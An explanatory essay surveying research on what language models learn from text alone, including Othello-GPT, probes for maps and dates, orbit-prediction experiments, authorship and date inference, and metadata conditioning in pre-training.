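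Neither theorem transfers directly to a model trained on web pages, and Merrill and colleagues say clearly that they prove nothing about natural languages. The first theorem doesn't apply to English, which isn't strongly transparent because "I", "here" and "the president" change their referents. The second shows that no learner can succeed on one contrived family of languages, which leaves open whether English resembles that family. It also counts a learner as failing if it makes any error at all. If n can't exceed a million, a learner can find M with about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range, and a model that went wrong only on larger numbers would still have largely understood the program. The difficulty isn't specific to text either. Somebody who ran the programs and watched the output, but never saw M, couldn't rule out a limit just above the largest n they had tried.

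Real text is also less helpful than the oracle. It contains answers only to questions that writers happened to address, and some of those answers are false. The truth of an English sentence also depends on the state of the world outside the text, which the formal model leaves out. Merrill and colleagues expect such complications to make English harder to learn than code, but they leave the proof to future work.

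A later result is more encouraging. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities of a perfect language model contain enough information to tell whether one sentence entails another. The proof assumes that writers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which include being informative without being wordy. Such writers seldom add a sentence that the previous one already implies, so entailment affects how often sentences occur together. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) sets out the assumptions in detail, including that long or complex sentences are less likely. Real writers also repeat, summarise and explain themselves, so actual text follows this pattern less closely than the proof requires.

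### Meaning as a role among concepts

These proofs assume that expressions have values and concern whether a learner can track them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, doubt that most words get their meaning from reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, so the term can't just mean the stamps they have seen. Piantadosi and Hill think the meaning lies mainly in the concept's role, in this case as something that one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. If a model connects stamps with payment, letters and delivery in the right ways, it has part of that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, and grant that the octopus lacks some aspects, such as what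 a coconut looks like.

Text should contain evidence of these roles because human concepts produced it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity causes. They also cite a result that, in a physical system with several changing quantities, a record of just one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. This shows that a limited record can contain more information than one would guess, but it doesn't show that text is such a record.

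The previous section's objection to relational grounding, that many different networks of words could be equally coherent, still applies. In the mirror-image world every concept has the same role as it has here, so roles alone don't determine which hand "left" refers to. But the example also suggests that very little might be missing, since pointing out a single left hand is enough to settle everything else about left and right.

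Researchers have been divided on how much a model can learn about the world from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports that Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that researchers can settle the question only by examining what the models have learned.

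### Directions, colours and pictures

Pavlick had already tried something like the single left hand in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022). Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that tied words to directions or colours, then tested them on related words. Each direction example was a small grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a word such as "east" for the 1's position. Each colour example paired a name with its RGB code, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. In the harder test, the examples covered only part of a domain, such as north and east but not south and west, or mainly shades of red, and the models had to name the rest.

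Web pages contain plenty of RGB codes, so a model might simply have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. In a rotated world the examples call east "north", and the correct name for every other direction turns by the same amount, so memorised answers are wrong but the relations between the words still hold. In a random world they shuffled the names, which destroys the relations too. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, named unseen concepts correctly on its first attempt at these rates:

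| Domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The rotation barely lowered GPT-3's scores, as one would expect if it relied on the relations between words. However, its success rates were low, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". With three attempts per question, GPT-3 reached 60% on compass directions, compared with 9% in the random world. The four GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to chance on directions at the first attempt. The tests also represented the world only as text.

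A larger question is whether a model trained on text arranges concepts the same way as a model trained on pictures. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the two arrangements grow more alike as models improve because both reflect the same world. Tests in 2026 gave it only partial support. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the similarity levels off for recent language models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 204 pairs of language and vision models and, after correcting for model size, found little sign that the overall arrangements converge, though the models still tended to place the same items close together. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the similarity keeps rising for newer language models if the image captions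 are clean and informative enough. Even so, a language model and a vision model resemble each other much less than two vision models do.

Similarity scores of this kind don't show that the shared arrangement affects what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports more direct evidence. For each word, the researchers computed a vector that captures how a model's internal activations influence its output. They then found a single rotation that roughly maps the vectors of a text-only language model onto those of a vision model. When they added a word's rotated vector to an image-describing model's activations for one region of an image, the model named a different object there. A rotated vector also raised the score of the matching class in an image classifier that had never trained on text. The rotation worked for words that the researchers hadn't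 used to fit it, so a limited set of known pairs was enough to connect many others, much as in Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds. But fitting the rotation still required some known pairs, which text alone can't supply.

### A board game

The board-game evidence mentioned earlier is unusually clear because researchers can check everything in the game's world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Othello players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. Each transcript was a list of squares, such as A4. The model never received the board, the rules or even the information that the squares form a grid.

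After Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games of Othello, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because they trained another copy without the quarter of games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Slightly larger nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network of the same design. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes also succeed if they label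 each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations partway through the computation until the probe gave a board with one disc changed, then let the model continue. Its predictions then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout.

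Othello-GPT therefore learned about a board from text that never describes one. But an Othello transcript determines the position exactly, and every transcript in the synthetic data followed the rules. Ordinary writing leaves out most of the situation it describes, and some of what it includes is wrong.

### Maps and dates

The best-known attempt to find such a representation in models trained on ordinary text is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama-2 models tens of thousands of place names, people's names, titles of works and headlines, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and trained linear probes to predict a location or date from those activations. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names, titles and headlines that the probes had not trained on. R² is the share of the variation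 that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| Publication date of *New York Times* headlines | 0.746 |

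Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence for "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", rather than a large collection of superficial statistics. But they noted that a probe could score well even if the model had no map and only stored which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put nearer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16%, where chance is 50%. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a real map.

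Three years later, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran the same test on static word embeddings, which are much simpler than a language model. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, and Barenholtz represented a name by the average of its words' vectors. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. On the same data, his probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached 0.87 and 0.78. Much of the difference came from knowing which place or person a name refers to. With fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which remove that ambiguity, R² was about 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death.

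Barenholtz also found that country membership accounts for most of the score. Always guessing the middle of each place's country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is better than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, though still well above the 0.06 for word averages. Llama-2's median error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors. When he left out whole continents, every method did worse than always guessing the average location of the missing continent.

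The vector for a place name reflects the place's location through its closeness to certain other words. Names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further south have vectors closer to words such as "dengue". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in word-embedding models, map-like and timeline-like arrangements follow from simple statistics of which words occur together, and finds similar shapes in larger language models.

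These results weaken the claim that a decoded map shows more than word statistics. But text still carries information about geography, since a map can be decoded from those statistics only because neighbouring places share languages, diseases and spelling conventions. Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between superficial statistics and representations of the real world is therefore too simple.

### What a successful probe shows

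A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from a model's activations. Researchers need further tests to conclude that training put the information there, that the model has a map or a board rather than a set of associations, or that the information affects the model's output. Li and colleagues compared their probes with probes of an untrained network, and Barenholtz compared Gurnee and Tegmark's probes with probes of static vectors. Only an intervention like the one on Othello-GPT tests whether a model uses the information.

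A language model can represent information without using it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment by Lepori and colleagues in which language models read a random walk through a hidden network of locations. The models' activations came to reflect the network's layout, but the models largely failed to use it. A probe can also fail to detect information that is present, as linear probes on Othello-GPT did until researchers changed the labels.

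Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a trained model a small amount of further training on a new task and looked at how it generalised. They reasoned that if pre-training had given it an internal model of the board, two lists of Othello moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer on any new task about positions. They assigned each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained on a few examples, and measured how often lists that lead to the same position got the same label. A transformer pre-trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without any pre-training scored 0.708.

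This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Othello-GPT uses an internal board whenever it needs one. Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended to group different positions together if they allow the same next moves. When they trained one to write out the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. A transformer can work out what it needs from the full list of moves at each step, so it may have little need for a single complete representation of the board. Li and colleagues' intervention shows that information about the board affects the moves Othello-GPT predicts, but Vafa and colleagues' test shows that such information needn't carry over to a different task.

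### Orbits without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict data accurately also learns the law behind the data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the positions of the sun and planets as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict them. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

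They then trained the model further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to describe the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

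The comparison isn't entirely fair to the transformer. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions contain little information about the mass, which the force formula includes. But a model that knew the law and lacked only the mass should still have made the force fall with the square of the distance, and the transformer didn't. A more important reason the comparison is unfair is that Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was then an ellipse, which Kepler's rules predict as well as Newton's do. The two theories gave the same data, as the two mirror-image worlds did, and training didn't reward the model for finding the force.

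Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so the model has to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and the model can't calculate distances without accurate positions. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that more training data improved the model's map of positions and more intervals made it worse.

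They then gave the model coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up, and limited the model to the last few positions. The model developed representations of Newton's forces when it could see only those few positions, but with a longer window it learned to fit ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had. So the failure was not inherent in learning by prediction. But Liu and colleagues chose the short window because they knew that Newton's law needs only the most recent positions, and nobody has comparable knowledge of everything that influenced a web page's text. The experiment is also relevant to document context, because it shows that what a model learns depends on how its developers present the same facts.

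### Smell, touch and movement

Some facts about the world rarely appear in writing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on text and images. Seven of the rating scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers checked whether each model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as people's ratings matched one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model fell short of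 this level of agreement.

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level for any sense or movement. It is unclear how much of GPT-4's success came from training on images. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger on scales that have more to do with vision, but Gemini was also trained on images and did no better than the text-only models on the senses. GPT-4 also nearly reached the human level for taste, which images don't convey and on which GPT-3.5 had done very badly. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, companies publish too little about training to separate the causes.

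One explanation Xu and colleagues offer for the weak results on movement is that people seldom describe it. Someone writing about picking a flower has no reason to mention the muscles involved, because readers already know. Similarly, writers often omit a document's date and place because its first readers already know them. Models may also have more knowledge of movement than their ratings suggest. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on such scales.

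Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a related difference in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked 21 models to list whatever comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings, social life, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Across 293 words, the correlation between a model's mix of categories and the human mix was at most 0.38, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably closer to the human mix.

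When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on given scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. Like the models in the random-walk experiment, these models had information that they didn't use unprompted. The lack of a body may not be the cause, because training a model to be an assistant also affects what it writes when asked for associations. The researchers checked several such explanations, including this training and the use of images, but none closed the gap.

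Most experiments on learning from text used small or fairly old models, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They prove major mathematical theorems, which would be very surprising if they had learned only superficial patterns. But developers also train them on images and by reinforcement learning, so their achievements can't show how much of their ability came from predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A fair test would need a base model of comparable size trained only on text.

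## Can a model infer who wrote a document, when and where?

A page's text depends partly on who wrote it, when and where. A model that can infer a board position from a list of moves may also be able to infer from a page's wording that an American wrote it in about 2016. The main objection to the claim that pre-training loses a document's context is that the text often reveals who wrote it and when, even after developers delete the record of those facts.

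### What a label adds to the text

Write c for a document's context, such as the year in which somebody wrote it. The sum over states of affairs in the previous section then becomes a sum over contexts:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every possible c

Statisticians call c a hidden variable, because it influences the data without appearing in it. An ideal predictor without labels still takes the context into account. It gives each possible context a probability and revises these probabilities after every token. A label replaces them with a certainty, so its value at position t is the uncertainty that it removes and the earlier text had not:

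H(Xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − H(Xₜ | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a sentence is about to name the president, and 60% of documents like this one date from one president's term and 40% from the next president's. Without a date, the uncertainty about the name is

−0.6 · log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 · log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or about 0.69 nats. The date settles the name, so the label saves all 0.97 bits. Now suppose that the page has already used wording that is nine times as common in documents from the earlier term. By Bayes' theorem the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is a probability of 93%. The uncertainty falls to 0.36 bits, and that is all the label can still remove. If the wording had instead favoured the later term by nine to one, 0.59 bits would remain, because the evidence would then point away from the commoner case.

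These savings, summed over all positions and averaged over documents, equal I(X; C), the most that knowing the context can save. They tend to come early in a document because a model's uncertainty about the context shrinks, on average, as it reads. This matters when developers cut long documents into pieces, as with Gopher, which had to infer a book's period and author from scratch in nearly every piece.

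### Recognising the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that learning to predict text leads a model to infer, at least roughly, the beliefs and intentions of whoever wrote it. He illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles without labels showing which kind of author wrote each one.

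A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy, which is probably as good as any reader could do. If each token is one proposition and the two sets don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw all five propositions from the same set about one time in sixteen, and will then be indistinguishable from a more selective author. That alone would cause errors in about 2% of articles. The network also used this information when generating text. When Andreas started it from the average activations for one of the selective kinds of author, 89% of the articles it generated fitted that author's beliefs.

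Examples from real text are less clear-cut. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was favourable with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. But Andreas also shows that GPT-3 could contradict what a writer had said about themselves. In one story, the writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and GPT-3 continued it by explaining that she always used to make it for them.

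Base models can sometimes name the writer of a text. A researcher who writes as janus tested GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as an assistant, by giving it forum comments, each followed by the words "comment by". The model gave the correct name about 92% probability for a comment by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, but only about 6% for one by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. A weaker base model, davinci-002, gave about 1% for gwern and almost 0% for Barnes.

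The low figure for Barnes understates the evidence in her comment, because her name started from a much lower probability than gwern's. Her name was about 1,100 times as likely after her own comment as after gwern's, while gwern's was about 35 times as likely after his own comment as after hers. By this measure, the wording gave stronger evidence for Barnes. As Jacob Pfau pointed out in a reply preserved in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, gwern is an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site.

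The same effect complicates later reports. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her in April 2026 from 125 words of an unpublished column. justismills replied in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Piper is the best-known writer in a particular style, so a model would tend to guess her name for anybody who writes that way. Piper's own tests give this some support. The model could not name friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes recognised their circle and named better-known members of it, including Piper.

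A much larger test leaves little doubt that models can identify who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

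These models are finished assistants that can reason at length before answering, whereas a model in pre-training has to predict the next token without writing anything out first. Desai and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in a smaller test on Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 was right nearly 90% of the time at every setting for accounts it rated as very familiar. For accounts it rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts. So a model can have information about a less familiar writer but be unable to retrieve it quickly enough to help predict the next word.

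Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, 2025) identified authors from the probabilities that pre-trained models assign to tokens, without training the models on labelled examples. The method worked better with larger models.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested whether an article's author could be identified from the activations of base models with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the first 100 tokens of 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors and trained probes on 70% of the articles. On the remaining articles, probes of the later layers identified the author every time. The researchers compared models at an intermediate layer because they considered such layers to preserve the signal without being too specialised. The model trained on plain text scored lowest at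 that layer, and models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels scored highest. Labels thus seem to make authorship easier to extract, though a model that always receives them might become less able to do without them.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because the probes chose among only thirteen journalists and were trained on labelled examples of each one's work. A probe can also succeed by detecting a journalist's usual subjects rather than their writing style.

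### Style or subject?

For predicting text, it hardly matters whether a model recognises a writer by subject or by style, since both narrow down what comes next. But a model that relies on subject will struggle to identify a writer who turns to a new subject. In the forum discussion *claude knows who you are*, one commenter reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from the content.

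Desai and colleagues tested whether a model can identify the authors of 34 recent papers about language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on it. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model received the full text and was asked to name an author, it was correct for 76% of the papers. Topic alone therefore explains little of the result, but besides style, a full paper contains a method, a set of favourite references and often citations of the authors' own work. Of 1,559 public reviews of journal papers, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and for 17% of the rest.

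The models' own explanations are weaker evidence than these comparisons. Piper found that Claude and ChatGPT often gave nonsensical reasons even when they correctly named her as the author. Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in four models' explanations and found about 96% of them supported, but a claim about a writer can be true without being the reason the model chose that name.

Some explanations show how several weak clues could combine. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* and gave three reasons: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how income relates to happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The spelling is a clue to where the reviewer works or learned English. Even without the name, the model could have used such clues to predict "behaviour" instead of "behavior"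 in the next paragraph.

### Recognising the date

Language changes, so a document's wording can also indicate when it was written. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes a method from 2005 that dated documents by comparing their words with the vocabulary of different periods. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues trained a modern equivalent, a classifier that gives a passage a probability for each of 36 periods. They used it to judge whether language models could convincingly imitate writing from 1831 to 1930.

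The models mostly couldn't write answers that fit the period, although they were better at recognising them. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A classifier most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose. When a model trained only on text from 1880 to 1914 wrote the continuations, the classifier most often dated them to the right period. But GPT-4o is an assistant, and its assistant training may have fixed its style, so a base model might have kept to the period better.

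Underwood and colleagues' tests of base models avoid that problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to several possible answers. Each question stated a date and usually a type of source. When the task was to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, Talkie 1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on historical text, preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time. A Talkie model of the same size trained on web text did so 18.2% of the time. Since the questions gave the date, the web-trained model didn't have to work out the period. It had learned too little about how people wrote then, or hadn't learned to connect that knowledge with a stated date.

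van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a similar gap with a simpler test. They gave 13 base models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs, such as "was", with those of present and future ones, such as "is" and "will". The first year for which the past tense was less likely served as the model's current year. On average, it was within about ten months of the end of the model's training data. Yet base models gave scattered answers to prompts such as "The year is". For one whose data ran to 2023, the answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

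This measures which date the model treats as the present by default, not its estimate of when a particular document was written. The tenses largely follow how often such phrases occur in the training data. Few pages in a collection that ends in 2023 could describe that year in retrospect, so most of the collection's text about 2023 is in the present or future tense.

Another experiment is closer to the hidden-variable account. If a text states that the current year is 1988, an ideal predictor should treat 2005 as the future. van Adrichem and colleagues stated the current year in the system prompt, the instructions that an assistant receives before a conversation, and tried 351 different years. A 1-billion-parameter model that they had trained with system prompts gave the stated year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but shifted its verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Among the newer and mostly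 larger models they tested, the best, Qwen3.5-27B, shifted its tenses correctly in 53.3% of cases, and larger models were not consistently better. Dates that a model has trained with might have more effect than a date in a prompt. But these models were told the year explicitly and mostly failed to adjust their tenses, so we can't assume that a model makes full use of context it has to infer.

### Where the text isn't enough

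An author's name is hardest to infer from a short text. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of stories with fewer than 500 words and 43% of those with more than 4,000. Claude could identify Piper from 125 words of a political column, but it needed about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. Inference is hardest at the opening of a document, because even a perfect reader has no evidence at the first token. The barbecue notice is so short that a model has little evidence even by the end.

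Most writers are also unknown to any model. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named every story author with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, but only 4% of those with no profile there. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on posts by obscure bloggers, with the candidates identified only by labels. The best model chose correctly 43% of the time from three candidates and 8% of the time from fifteen, which is not much better than guessing. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that the test was nearly impossible because the labels carried no information about anybody's style. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored 84% at telling unfamiliar writers apart when it was given a sample of each candidate's writing.

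A model that can't name an unknown writer may still infer the writer's country, profession or decade, which are often more useful than a name for predicting the next word. Results on naming writers therefore underestimate how much context models infer from ordinary pages. The most striking successes at naming involve writers with a great deal of text online, so they exaggerate how well models can identify individual writers in general.

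Models can also misattribute text because a writer's style can change, be disguised or be imitated. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports that three models identified him from single recent paragraphs but not from any of four college application drafts he wrote in 2003. Piper, however, was identified from a college application essay written 15 years before her test. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite peer reviews to hide the author's style, accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. They also had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. For users it had detailed knowledge of and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user 45% of the time.

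Some facts about a document can't be inferred from its wording. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition for Greek papyri, includes a test of dating papyri from their text alone. The researchers excluded literary papyri because a model would estimate when the work was composed, not when the copy was made. It would date a first-century copy of Homer centuries too early because Homer's language is much older. The same problem arises when a website reposts an old article.

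The barbecue notice is another example. Several radio stations posted it, so no reader could tell from the shared text which station's site it came from. A label naming the station would not help a model predict that text, because the text is the same on every site. But KMPT's version ends with an extra sentence inviting readers to click for more, and the label would help there, since nothing earlier in the notice shows whether that sentence is coming. A label improves prediction only where the context affects what comes next and the text so far hasn't revealed that context. The station's name could still matter in deciding how far to believe the notice, but the loss on the notice itself would not measure that benefit.

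## Do models learn faster when documents are labelled with their source?

Feng and colleagues' argument holds only if training on labelled documents makes a model better at answering unlabelled questions. Several teams have tested this by training one model with labels and another without.

In a technique called metadata conditioning, developers place metadata, such as a web address, before each document and train the model to predict the text that follows. The technique goes back to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues presented in 2019. To give users control over the output, they put "control codes", such as a web address or the name of a Reddit forum, in front of the training documents. A user could then supply a code and get text of that kind. In January 2025, Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested whether labels also let a model learn more from the same amount of text, in *Metadata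 Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

### Adding an address, then taking it away

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a field. Gao and colleagues used the domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, because most web datasets already store it.
2. Place it before the text of each document.
3. Mask its loss, so that the model receives the address but isn't trained to predict it.
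4. Train on ordinary documents without addresses for the last 10% of pre-training. This final stretch is the cooldown.

In this format, the barbecue notice would look like this:

```
URL: klyq.com

Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula!
[the rest of the notice]
```

With m for the metadata, the loss during the first 90% of training is

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ), summed over t = 1, …, n

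where x₁ to xₙ are the document's own tokens. In the cooldown, m disappears and the formula is the ordinary one again. In preliminary experiments, the Princeton team found that training on the address tokens as well slightly lowered the model's scores.

The cooldown matters much more. The team trained models with 1.6 billion parameters in four ways and tested them all without addresses. These are their average scores on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and common sense, with five solved examples in each prompt:

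| Training documents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% with addresses and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none | 56.7 |

The model trained with an address on every document did badly when tested without one. Most of the drop came from two of the ten tests. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model. A 20% cooldown worked as well as a 10% one, with an average score of 56.8, but a 30% cooldown reduced the average to 56.2.

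The measured benefit also depends on whether the model can use one document in a window to predict the next. Gao and colleagues blocked this in their main experiments. When they allowed it, the ordinary model's score dropped from 55.7 to 55.0, while the score of the model trained with addresses dropped only from 56.7 to 56.6. An address also marks where a new document begins, which may help a model ignore the unrelated text before it. Developers who let models use earlier documents in this way might therefore gain more from adding addresses.

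### One point, or a third of the data

The scores of 55.7 and 56.7 come from models trained on 160 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM project's filtered web text. An ordinary model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so Gao and colleagues report that addresses let a model match ordinary training with 33% less data. Using a classifier to pick the best 70% of documents from a larger pool raised the score only to 56.0, and running the classifier takes extra computation.

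The one-point gain and the saving of a third of the tokens are the same result expressed in different units. The saving looks larger because, at this stage of training, another 80 billion tokens improved the ordinary model by only one point. An error of half a point in the comparison would therefore change the estimated saving by about 40 billion tokens.

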